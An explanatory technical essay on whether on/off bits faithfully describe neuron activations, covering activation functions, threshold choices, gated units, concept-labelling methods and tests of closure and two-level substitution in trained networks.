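# Whether on/off bits are a faithful description of neuron activations

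## Units, thresholds and Boolean functions

An artificial neural network consists of many units, also called neurons. Each unit takes in a list of numbers and outputs a single number, which goes to the units in the next layer. One unit might output 0 for one input to the network, 0.03 for another and 41.7 for a third. People who study trained networks often pick a cut-off and record a 1 when the output is above it and a 0 otherwise. They then describe the unit as a switch, using a table of ones and zeros or a short logical formula. This description is easier to read and compute with, but it discards the size of the output. Whether it is still faithful depends on how the network uses that size.

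### What a unit computes

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight (a number learned in training), adds up the products, and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the pre-activation. A fixed function, the activation function, then turns the pre-activation into the unit's output, its activation.

Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give the example of a unit with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and no bias. For inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, its weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. A second unit in the same layer has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, and its sum for the same inputs is about −3.02. A bias shifts the sum up or down. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, note that a bias is equivalent to a threshold of the opposite sign. With a bias of −2.5, for example, the pre-activation is positive exactly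 when the weighted sum exceeds 2.5.

The step activation function outputs 0 for a negative pre-activation z and 1 otherwise, so pre-activations of 0.01 and 1,000 give the same result. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), is a smoothed step that rises gradually from near 0 for very negative z to near 1 for very positive z. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), changes negative values to 0 and leaves positive values unchanged, so its output has no upper limit. The Gaussian error linear unit (GELU) is z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. It is nearly z for large positive z and nearly 0 for very negative z, but for mildly negative z it dips to a minimum of about −0.17.

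| Pre-activation | Step | Sigmoid | ReLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.004 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 3 | 2.996 |

In *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) write ReLU as its input z multiplied by a gate that is 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. They derive GELU by making the gate random, with probability Φ(z) of being 1, and taking the average output. At z = 1, the gate is 1 about 84% of the time, so the average output is about 0.84.

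GELU is widely used, and *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), a paper on game-playing networks, names the language models BERT and GPT as the best-known cases. GELU's gate opens gradually, so *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (2026) sorts pre-activations into closed, transition and open regions and reports how often each occurs. Whether a unit in the transition region counts as "on" or "off" depends on the chosen threshold.

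### From all-or-none neurons to graded ones

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, modelled a nerve cell as an "all-or-none" element. Their neuron fires when enough of its excitatory synapses are active within a short window, but a single active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing. Since a neuron either fires or does not, they could treat its firing as a proposition that is true or false at a given moment. They proved that every net without loops can be described in propositional logic (AND, OR and NOT) with some added notation for time. They also proved the converse, that every expression of the kind they defined describes the behaviour of some net.

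McCulloch and Pitts wrote that neither of them considered the formal equivalence a factual explanation. They thought that the thresholds of real neurons change continuously with electrical and chemical conditions, and claimed only that these changes do not affect the logical conclusions.

Researchers stopped using the step function in trained networks because the standard training method needs the slope of the activation function. The method adjusts each weight in proportion to the effect that a tiny change in it would have on the network's error, and computing that effect requires the slope. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, note that the slope of a step is infinite at the threshold and zero everywhere else, so a tiny change in a weight almost always has no effect and gives the method no basis for adjusting the weight. They used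 the sigmoid instead. Its output never reaches 0 or 1 unless the weights are infinitely large, so for tasks with yes/no answers they typically trained the network towards outputs of 0.1 and 0.9.

A sigmoid unit's output stays between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.97 can be read as approximately "on". Hendrycks and Gimpel recount that as networks grew deeper, the sigmoid proved less effective than ReLU, which brought back a hard threshold at zero. A ReLU unit outputs exactly zero below that threshold but can output any positive number above it, so it is more switch-like than a sigmoid when it is off and much less so when it is on.

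### Bits, Boolean functions and juntas

A unit's activation bit is 1 if its activation exceeds a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise. Replacing activations with their bits is called binarization. For example, with ReLU and a threshold of 0, the first of Feucht and Bau's two units outputs 0.666 and has bit 1, while the second outputs 0 and has bit 0.

A Boolean function takes a finite number of inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. A truth table defines the function by listing its output for every combination of inputs. With n inputs the table has 2^n rows, and each row's output can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^n) different functions, which is 16 for two inputs and 256 for three.

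*Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks*, an essay on very small networks, gives an example that shows both bits and activations. The unit has two inputs, each with a weight of one third, and no activation function, so its output is just the weighted sum. Outputs of 0.5 or more round to 1.

| First input | Second input | Output | Rounded output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |
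| 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.666 | 1 |

The last column is the truth table of AND. It has two distinct values, while the column before it has three. According to the essay, the binarized view leaves out a good deal of information, especially when the output feeds further layers.

With a step activation, the on/off description can be exact. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih et al., 2020) studies networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose units all use the step. Every unit then receives bits and outputs a bit, so it is exactly a Boolean function, whatever its weights. The paper's example has inputs A, B and C, weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05, and a bias of −0.52. It outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. If C is 0, this happens when A or B is 1. If C is 1, both A and B must be 1. The unit therefore computes "(not C and (A or B)) or (C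 and A and B)". Later units receive only its output, so the formula omits nothing they could use. Weights of 1, 1 and −1 with a bias of −1 give the same formula, and substituting them in a network of this type would not change any output.

*Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks* counts 14 of the 16 two-input Boolean functions that a single unit of this type can compute. The exceptions are XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and its negation. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams show that two units are enough for XOR. A hidden unit turns on only when both inputs are on, and its weight of −2 then keeps the output unit off. In a network of step units, one can therefore write a formula for each unit and substitute the formulas into one another to get an exact formula for the whole network.

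Such formulas are only useful if they are short, so it matters how many inputs a function depends on. *Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2025) defines a k-junta as a Boolean function that depends on at most k of its input variables. *Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2018) states this more concretely, as the condition that some function of only k of the variables gives the same output as the original on every input. For example, f(x1, x2, x3) = x1 AND x3 is a 2-junta, because changing x2 never changes the result. The unit of Shi and colleagues is a 3-junta but not a 2-junta, because each of A, B and C affects the result for some setting of the other two.

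A truth table for 100 variables has about 10^30 rows, but if the function is a 5-junta, a table with 32 rows is enough to specify it. The definition of a junta also applies to functions with bit inputs and a real-valued output, and *Junta Distance Approximation with Sub-Exponential Queries* (2021) states it in that form. We can therefore ask how many inputs a unit's activation depends on, and separately how many its on/off bit depends on.

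### Why researchers turn graded units back into bits

Binarizing activations is appealing mostly for what one can do with the bits afterwards. Suppose someone suspects that a unit in an image network responds to snow. Each spot in a picture either shows snow or doesn't, but the unit's activation there is a number. Binarizing the activation makes the two directly comparable, usually by intersection over union, which is the number of spots where both are on divided by the number where at least one is. If the unit is on at 20 spots, snow covers 30, and 15 are common to both, the score is 15/35, or about 0.43.

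Feucht and Bau describe a study of a network that classifies scenes. The study counted a unit as on where its activation was in the top 1% of its range of responses, and used a separate model to mark where each concept appeared. Some units in the later layers matched planes, heads or fur. Silencing one unit that matched snow lowered accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9–10%.

Programs can also analyze a formula automatically. SAT solvers search for an assignment of true and false that satisfies it, and other programs compile it into a diagram that makes many questions quick to answer. Shi and colleagues compile units this way to measure robustness, meaning the smallest number of input bits that must flip to change the output. In their three-input example, the unit is on when A = 1, B = 1, C = 0. No single flip turns it off, but flipping B and C together does, so the robustness there is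 2. Compiling a unit is hard in the worst case. If the weights and threshold are whole numbers, though, the work grows only with the number of inputs times the sum of the absolute values of the weights and threshold, and one can get whole numbers by rounding real weights to a fixed precision. This let them compile units with hundreds of inputs, where earlier work had stopped at dozens.

The same machinery can explain a single decision. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives methods for finding the smallest set of facts about an input that guarantees the decision, and the smallest change that would reverse it. For A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 above, the fact that A and B are both 1 guarantees the decision whatever the value of C. Darwiche attributes the field's bias towards Boolean logic to its "potent and vast computational machinery", which took decades to develop. That is a reason of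 convenience, and the tutorial itself keeps variables with more than two states as they are, on the grounds that this matters for what the explanations mean.

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) applies the same treatment to GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 3,072 GELU units in each of its 12 layers. Balogh counted a unit as on when its output exceeded 0.1, binarized the units whose firing differed most between groups of words, and read the patterns of bits as pseudocode. He starts from an analogy with Claude Shannon, who showed in 1937 that circuits of electrical relays carry out Boolean algebra. Engineers had until then analysed such circuits through current and impedance, but Shannon could ignore the amount of current because, as Balogh puts it, 5 milliamps and 50 milliamps both meant "on".

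### An example unit

A small ReLU unit makes it possible to check the analogy by hand. Its inputs x1, x2 and x3 are each 0 or 1, and its output is

h = ReLU(3x1 + x2 + x3 − 2.5).

There are only eight cases. The last column gives the activation bit with the threshold at 0.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | Pre-activation | h | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
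| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

When x1 is 0, the other two inputs can contribute at most 2, which is short of the 2.5 needed, so h is 0 whatever they are. When x1 is 1, the pre-activation is 3 − 2.5 + x2 + x3 = 0.5 + x2 + x3. This is always positive, so ReLU leaves it alone. Both cases fit into one expression:

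h = x1(0.5 + x2 + x3).

The unit is on exactly when x1 = 1, so its bit is a copy of x1 (a 1-junta), and this one-variable formula is correct in all eight rows. But when the unit is on, it outputs 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5, depending only on x2 and x3, which the formula omits. In a relay circuit, 5 milliamps and 50 milliamps have the same effect on whatever comes next, but in a neural network 0.5 and 2.5 may not.

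## Where to put the threshold

With the threshold at 0, the example unit is on in four of its eight cases, and the bit depends only on x1. With the same weights, the unit is on in three cases when the threshold is 1 and in one case when it is 2, and at both of these thresholds the bit depends on all three inputs. Whether a unit is "on" therefore depends on the threshold the researcher picks as well as on the unit.

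If a unit's activations fall into two groups with a gap between them, every threshold in the gap gives the same bits, as any threshold from 0 to just below 0.5 does for the example unit. If the activations spread over a continuous range, moving the threshold always reclassifies some inputs, so researchers need a reason to choose one threshold over another.

### The usual cut-offs

| Type of unit | Usual cut-off | Reason for it | Activations that count as off |
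|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | The output is exactly 0 below it | Only 0 |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | It corresponds to a pre-activation of 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| GELU | A small positive number, such as 0.1 | It ignores outputs close to 0 | −0.17 to 0.1 |
| Any | The top 0.5% or 1% of the unit's own activations | It needs no natural zero and suits any scale | The other 99% or more |

For ReLU units, zero is the threshold with the strongest justification. An output of 0 adds nothing to the weighted sums in the next layer, so the only information the bit loses is how strongly an "on" unit is activated. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) used this threshold for a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. One unit's activation reached 29.31 on one pair of sentences, and an activation of 0.01 would have given the same bit.

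A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its pre-activation is 0, so a cut-off of 0.5 gives the same bit as a step unit with the same weights. But a sigmoid unit that is off still has a nonzero output. Pre-activations of −0.5 and 0.5 get different bits, and their outputs, 0.38 and 0.62, differ by 0.24. Pre-activations of −5 and −0.5 get the same bit, but their outputs, 0.01 and 0.38, differ by 0.37. The cut-off is good only if the unit's output is rarely near the middle of its range.

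Zero is a possible threshold for GELU, since the output is positive exactly when the pre-activation is. Balogh's cut-off of 0.1 in GPT-2 corresponds to a pre-activation of about 0.18 and keeps barely positive outputs from counting as firing. It is also a little inconsistent, because GELU's lowest output, −0.17, counts as off even though it is further from zero than 0.1 is.

A negative cut-off would not fix this, because GELU is not monotone, as Oskin (2026) points out in *Through the Looking Glass*, a study of how language models' components produce each word. GELU reaches its minimum at a pre-activation of about −0.75 and rises on both sides, so pre-activations of −0.25 and −1.5 both give an output of about −0.10. With a cut-off at an output of −0.1, the unit would be on for pre-activations above about −0.25, off between about −0.25 and −1.5, and on again below about −1.5.

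### Units with two factors

Many recent language models use a kind of unit for which no single cut-off is natural. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use SwiGLU. A SwiGLU unit computes two different weighted sums of the same inputs, here called g and u, and outputs

Swish(g) · u, where Swish(g) = g · sigmoid(g).

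Swish, also known as SiLU, has nearly the same shape as GELU, including the dip below zero. The other factor, u, can be any number. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, draw out the consequence that a strong activation can have either sign. Four cases with made-up numbers show what happens to the bits:

| g | u | Swish(g) | Output | Bit if "on" means output > 0 | Bit if "on" means g > 0 |
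|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 2 | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −2 | −0.19 | 0.38 | 1 | 0 |

A bit that records whether the output is above 0 groups −5.72 with −0.38, and 0.38 with 5.72. A bit that records whether g is above 0 separates strong outputs from weak ones here, but it groups 5.72 with −5.72, even though these push the next layers in opposite directions.

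The first of these bits, "output above 0", has a deeper problem, because two networks that behave identically on every input can give it opposite values. Gerstner and Schütze note that a network does the same thing if one reverses the sign of both the weights that produce u and the weights that carry the unit's output onward, since the two reversals cancel. The sign of the output therefore has meaning only in combination with the outgoing weights.

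Gerstner and Schütze found examples of both kinds of loss in the language model OLMo-7B. One unit in a late layer gives a strongly negative output when the context calls for a word about time but the model is not yet predicting "when". This output makes "when" more likely, and a positive output makes it less likely. Someone who looked only at the unit's highest activations would miss the first effect. Another unit mostly makes "again" less likely. But after a word such as "once", where "again" would be a plausible continuation, g is slightly below zero and u is positive, so the output is slightly negative and makes "again" more likely. If the model used ReLU instead of Swish, the output would be 0 and this effect would disappear.

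They picked these units because they expected them to be easy to interpret, so we can't tell from the examples how common such behaviour is. Oskin gives a rough count, based on tracing individual predictions in twelve publicly available models. In the gated models, nearly half of the units and attention channels carrying a prediction had negative activations, which is far too many to treat negative outputs as an exception.

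Researchers have dealt with this in at least two ways. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses only g, on the grounds that it determines whether the unit's output weights take effect. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) also treat g as determining whether the unit fires, but note that u determines the sign. They therefore describe each unit twice, once for positive activations and once for negative ones. They chose this method after comparing four ways of combining their evidence into a description. In effect, they use three states (off, positive and negative) instead of a bit's two.

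### When "slightly negative" matters

Both approaches still treat a negative g as off. The "again" unit is a counterexample, but it may be an unusual case. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested the assumption on a larger scale in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, all of which use SwiGLU. In each layer, they selected the roughly 1% of units whose g values had distributions furthest from a bell curve. They then set every negative g in these units to 0 and left the positive ones unchanged. Swish(0) is 0, so a unit's output becomes 0 wherever a threshold at zero would count the unit as off.

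The models became much worse at grammar, which Kong and colleagues measured by checking whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. Editing 2% of the units doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in Llama and Mistral. In Qwen it took 5%. The same edit to randomly chosen units did much less damage. To match the rise in perplexity from 1% of the selected units, Kong and colleagues had to edit 20% to 50% of the units with the most bell-shaped distributions, and even then grammar stayed largely intact. Performance on tests of science questions and common sense suffered more.

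They also looked at one GELU unit in a smaller model, Pythia 1.4B, to see how negative values could be useful. From 1,000 random pairs of words in context, they took the ten that the unit separated most, relative to how similar the inputs were. In eight of the ten, both pre-activations were negative, one much more so than the other. A threshold at zero gives both words in such a pair the same bit, but GELU brings the very negative value close to 0 and leaves the mildly negative one visibly below it, so the next layer can still distinguish them.

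Treating negative values as off seems to lose little information for most units, but it loses a great deal for a small group. One can find candidates for that group by looking at the distribution of each unit's pre-activations before choosing a threshold.

### How quantile cut-offs came into use

A quantile cut-off doesn't depend on where zero is. The practice spread through Network Dissection, a method for labelling the units of image networks that David Bau and colleagues published in 2017. For each unit, the method finds the value that the activation exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in all images of a dataset, and binarizes the activations at that value. It then uses intersection over union (IoU) to compare the result with hand-drawn outlines of "sky", "bed" and so on, and labels the unit with the best match. The later snow-unit study that Feucht and Bau describe used the top 1%.

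Mu and Andreas kept the 0.5% rule for image units but counted a language unit as on whenever its activation was above 0. They also replaced single labels with logical formulas. For images, they studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. A program started from the best single concepts, added others with AND, OR and NOT, and kept the ten best formulas at each step. For one unit, "water" scored 0.14, "water OR river" 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" 0.16. Network Dissection labelled another unit "bullring", but the longer formula showed that it responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. The average score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts.

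With a quantile threshold, every unit is on equally often, whatever its scale or activation function, which makes scores easier to compare. But the threshold depends on the dataset as well as the network. If someone removes half the snowy pictures, the cut-off for a snow unit falls, and some positions that were off become on, although the network is the same. A ReLU unit that is positive at 40% of positions counts as off at nearly all of those positions. The quantile also limits the IoU. If a concept covers 5% of all positions and a unit is on at 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even if every "on" position lies inside the concept. Some of the low scores in this literature may therefore come from the threshold and not from the units.

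### What high cut-offs leave out

Labelling a unit by its top activations is reasonable if those activations account for most of its effect on the network's output. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on ResNet-50, a larger image network, using the ImageNet validation images. Each unit here is a channel, which applies the same weights at every position and so produces a grid of activations. They set the whole grid to 0 for one channel at a time and recorded how the network's output changed on each image.

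They defined a channel's impact on an image as (ΔAcc − ΔL)/2. Here ΔAcc is the change in accuracy that the channel causes on that image, as a fraction of the network's total accuracy, and ΔL is the change in loss (the penalty for wrong or unsure predictions), as a fraction of the total loss. The impact is positive if the channel helps. They then ranked the images by the channel's average activation and added up the absolute impacts, starting from the highest activation. If every image mattered equally, the top 10% of images would account for 10% of the total impact.

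| Images with the highest activation | Share of total impact | Impact per image, compared with the average image |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 8.6 times |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.52% | 7.6 times |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 5.1 times |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 3.1 times |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 1.5 times |

An image in the top 0.2% matters far more than an average one, but there are so few of these images that together they account for only 1.5% of the channel's impact. The top half of the images accounts for 85% of the impact in the last group of layers but only 55% in the first layer, close to the 50% that an even spread would give.

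Two features of the measure probably make the spread look somewhat more even than it is. First, it adds absolute values, so every small disturbance to the loss counts, whether it helps or harms, and these add up across tens of thousands of images. Second, it ranks whole images, while Network Dissection's threshold applies to positions within images, and the top 0.5% of positions can be scattered over many more than 0.5% of the images. Still, neither effect is large enough to explain the gap between 1.5% and 100%.

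The result is evidence against high thresholds but not against a threshold of zero. ResNet-50 uses ReLU, so an inactive channel already outputs 0, and setting it to 0 changes nothing. The measured effect therefore comes entirely from images where the channel is above zero somewhere, and a threshold of zero would count the channel as on in all of them.

Lower activations can also mean something different from high ones. One ResNet-50 channel responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Another responded to different types of bird at different levels. The first channel looks like a snow detector if the threshold is high, but with a threshold at zero its bit means roughly "snow or a dog". Oikarinen and Weng suggest describing such a unit by a weighted sum of concepts. Their description of the snow channel begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97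 × sled, where each concept stands for the probability that it appears in the image.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, kept the logical formulas but fitted several to each unit. They used a standard clustering algorithm to divide a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, then searched for the best three-concept formula for each range. Mu and Andreas's method would have taken over an hour per formula, but a shortcut for estimating scores cut this to under two minutes.

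In the lowest of the five ranges, most of the formulas were like "Black OR Blue OR Grey". La Rosa and colleagues got the same kind of formula from untrained networks, so they took it to mean that the unit was not responding to anything in particular. By this standard, 93% of the units they sampled in ResNet-18 were unspecialised in the lowest range, 37% in the next, and almost none in the top three. In some units the concept became more specific as the activation rose, for example from streets in general to streets in particular settings. In others it changed completely. One unit, for example, matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

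This gives some support to a threshold above zero but well below the top 0.5%. A cut-off at zero mixes activations that match a concept with weak ones that match no concept. But those weak activations can still affect the output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), which covers the same algorithm, found that predictions changed about as much for the other activation ranges as for the narrow top range.

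La Rosa and colleagues also examined a layer of the DenseNet-161 network that has no ReLU, so its activations can be negative. Activations in the middle range, around zero, were unspecialised in 95% of units, while those in the lowest range were unspecialised in only 5%. Strongly negative activations matched concepts about as often as strongly positive ones, much as in gated units, so a threshold that keeps only the highest activations would discard values that match concepts.

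They judged that about 85% of units respond to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. Mu and Andreas had found 31% when they looked only at the top of the range. The two figures are not quite comparable, since five formulas give more chances to find unrelated concepts than one, and both figures depend on people's judgments of which labels are related. Still, the snow channel would lead one to expect a higher figure for the full range.

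### Scoring descriptions with and without bits

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 scores that researchers use to judge whether a description fits a unit. Some binarize the activations by counting the top few percent as on, and others use the activations as they are.

The first two tests by Oikarinen and colleagues check whether a score falls when a description is too narrow or too broad. Suppose a unit is on for pets, and six pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A score that only measures how many of the "on" pictures fit the description is perfect for both "pet" and "animal". IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". For the tests, Oikarinen and colleagues took the correct concept for a unit and either deleted half of its labels at random or added an equal number of wrong ones. A good score should fall in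 both cases. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests.

Five scores passed: IoU, the closely related F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. IoU and F1 use only bits. Several scores that use the full activations failed, including the difference between a unit's average activation with and without the concept. Scores usually failed because they handled rare concepts badly, and binarizing did not cause the failures.

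A further test used units whose correct description is known, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where each unit stands for one class. It measured how consistently each score ranks correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation got 0.88 and cosine similarity 0.87, while IoU and F1, which use binarized activations, got 0.81, even with a threshold tuned for each setting on a separate sample of units. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that binarizing discards useful information and that no single percentage suits every unit. The difference is modest, and it concerns only how well a label fits a unit's activations. A network could still behave very differently if it had to run on the bits.

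Some newer labelling methods use no threshold. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose a concept, then generates five pictures of it and scores the concept by the unit's average activation on them. The language model uses the scores to propose better concepts. This removes the arbitrary cut-off but not the bias towards narrow descriptions, which Oikarinen and colleagues found in scores that rely on generated pictures. If a unit responds to all fruit but most strongly to strawberries, "strawberry" will get a higher average than "fruit". To counter this, the language model finally combines the three best concepts into a broader one, which is then scored too.

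## Three meanings of "faithful"

Once a threshold is chosen, saying that on/off bits describe a network faithfully could mean that a unit's bit follows from the bits of its inputs, that the network would work as well if each unit had only two possible outputs, or that the bits are enough to predict something of interest. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true when the others are false.

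| Claim | What it says | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The bits of a unit's inputs determine the unit's own bit | Two cases with the same input bits but different output bits |
| Two-level substitution | The network behaves the same when each unit has one fixed "on" value and one fixed "off" value | A change in the network's behaviour after the substitution |
| Readout | A separate model can predict some property from the bits | Cases with the same bits but different values of the property |

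### Closure

Write b(a) for the activation bit of an activation a. Suppose a unit reads the activations a1, …, an, each with a nonzero weight, and outputs F(a1, …, an). Closure holds if there is a Boolean function g such that

b(F(a1, …, an)) = g(b(a1), …, b(an)).

The left side runs the unit on the real activations and then thresholds the result, while the right side thresholds the inputs first and then applies g to the bits. We can test whether the two sides are equal without guessing g by grouping cases by their input bits and checking whether the unit's own bit is constant within each group. If it is, each group corresponds to a row of g's truth table.

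The example unit, h = ReLU(3x1 + x2 + x3 − 2.5), satisfies closure with g = x1. It would satisfy closure with any weights, because its inputs are already 0 or 1 and thresholding them loses nothing. Closure can fail only when a unit's inputs are graded activations, as they are for most units beyond the first layer.

So let a second unit read h with a weight of 1 and a bias of −1, which means that it is on when h > 1. When x1 is 0, both units are off. The other four cases are:

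| x2 | x3 | h | Bit of h | Next unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | off |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | on |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | on |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | on |

The next unit computes x1 AND (x2 OR x3), which is off in the first row and on in the other three. The bit of h is 1 in all four rows, so it can't determine the next unit's bit. Closure therefore fails at this layer, although it holds for h.

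Raising the threshold for h from 0 to 1 would fix this, since the bit of h would then equal the next unit's bit. But if another unit took h as input with a bias of −2, it would be on only when h is 2.5. A threshold of 1 would not be enough to predict that unit, and no single bit of h could predict both units.

In networks whose units send only on/off signals, closure holds by construction, although the inputs may have to include past signals. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) studies units that add up incoming pulses over time, fire when the total reaches a threshold, and then reset to zero. With a threshold of 3, one pulse makes a unit fire only if the unit has already stored two. The running total is not a bit, but earlier pulses determine it. Kar and colleagues prove that a pattern of firing follows the network's rules exactly when it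 satisfies a set of Boolean equations, one for each unit and time step.

### Which inputs, and how many errors

Each of the three claims needs a domain, the set of inputs for which it is supposed to hold. The domain can be every possible input or only those the network receives in use. Closure fails for the next unit above only because of the input x = (1, 0, 0), so it holds exactly if the network never receives that input.

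Few trained units will pass an exact test, so the claims also need a tolerance. For closure, this can be a limit on the share of cases in which the best available g is wrong. The best g for the next unit is "on whenever h is on". If all eight inputs are equally common, it is wrong 12.5% of the time. If x1, x2 and x3 are independent, and x1 is 1 in 50% of cases while x2 and x3 are each 1 in 90%, it is wrong only 0.5% of the time. The weights are the same in both calculations, so an error rate means little without the input distribution.

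Small error rates in single units can also add up. In a layer of 1,000 units, an error rate of 0.5% per unit means five wrong bits on an average input. If the errors were independent, all 1,000 bits would be right on fewer than 1% of inputs. The effect of the wrong bits depends on what later layers do with them, so an error tolerance for single units doesn't show how well a whole network of Boolean functions would work.

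Some published tolerances are very loose. In *Respect the model*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2024) replaced each activation in one layer of an image classifier with 1 if it was positive and 0 if not. The network still did better than random guessing, whichever layer they chose. But with 1,000 classes, random guessing is right only 0.1% of the time, so a network could beat it while misclassifying most of the images it used to get right.

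A description can also be accurate on familiar inputs and fail on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on strings of brackets nested up to ten levels deep. They then simplified the attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions in the string using graded weights that add up to 1. One simplification set the largest weight to 1 and the rest to 0. This discards magnitudes much as binarizing unit activations does, although it applies to attention weights instead.

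The simplified model matched the original closely, even on bracket structures that were not in the training data. On more deeply nested strings the two diverged, and the simplified model was slightly more accurate than the original, which got about 75% right. It was still a wrong description of the original on those strings, because it gave correct answers that the original did not. Other simplifications made the model look less accurate than it was. When Friedman and colleagues compressed the vectors that determine attention to four dimensions, the model made nearly the same predictions as before on familiar structures but was less accurate than the original on new ones.

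### Two-level substitution

For two-level substitution, one replaces each activation a with

s = u if b(a) = 1, and s = v if b(a) = 0,

where u is a fixed "on" value and v a fixed "off" value for that unit. The rest of the network then runs on these values with its weights unchanged. The claim is that its behaviour stays the same up to a tolerance, such as the share of inputs on which the predicted class changes or the rise in the loss.

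For a ReLU unit with a threshold of 0, v is 0. A natural choice for u is the unit's mean activation when it is on, since this minimises the squared error. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2024) used a coarser version in *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations*, giving all units in a layer the same on value. This also removes differences in typical size between units, so a poor result is weaker evidence against bits than it would be if each unit had its own on value.

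For the example unit, u is (0.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 2.5)/4 = 1.5. With all eight inputs equally common, the size of the loss follows in three steps:

- The mean of h is 6/8 = 0.75 and the mean of h² is (0.25 + 2.25 + 2.25 + 6.25)/8 = 1.375, so the variance of h is 1.375 − 0.75² = 0.8125.
- The substitution is off by 1 when h is 0.5 and again when h is 2.5, and is exact in the other six cases, so the mean squared error is 2/8 = 0.25.
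- The share of the variance lost is 0.25/0.8125, or about 31%.

So h satisfies closure perfectly, but replacing it with even the best pair of fixed values loses almost a third of its variance. How much this changes the network depends on which units take h as input. The unit that is on when h > 1 now receives 1.5 whenever x1 is 1, so its bit is wrong on one input in eight. A unit that is on when h > 0.2 would keep the same bit on every input. A unit that outputs 10h would be off by 10 on two inputs.

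The substitution is exact if a unit has only one activation when it is on and only one when it is off. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (Li, Kratsios and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly looser test, without a threshold. A unit is Boolean if it outputs at most two distinct numbers over all combinations of 0/1 inputs to the network. For a ReLU unit with n inputs of 0 or 1, no bias, and random weights from a continuous distribution symmetric around zero, Li and colleagues prove that the chance of failing this test is at least 1 − (n + 2)/2^n. With ten inputs, that lower bound is about 98.8%.

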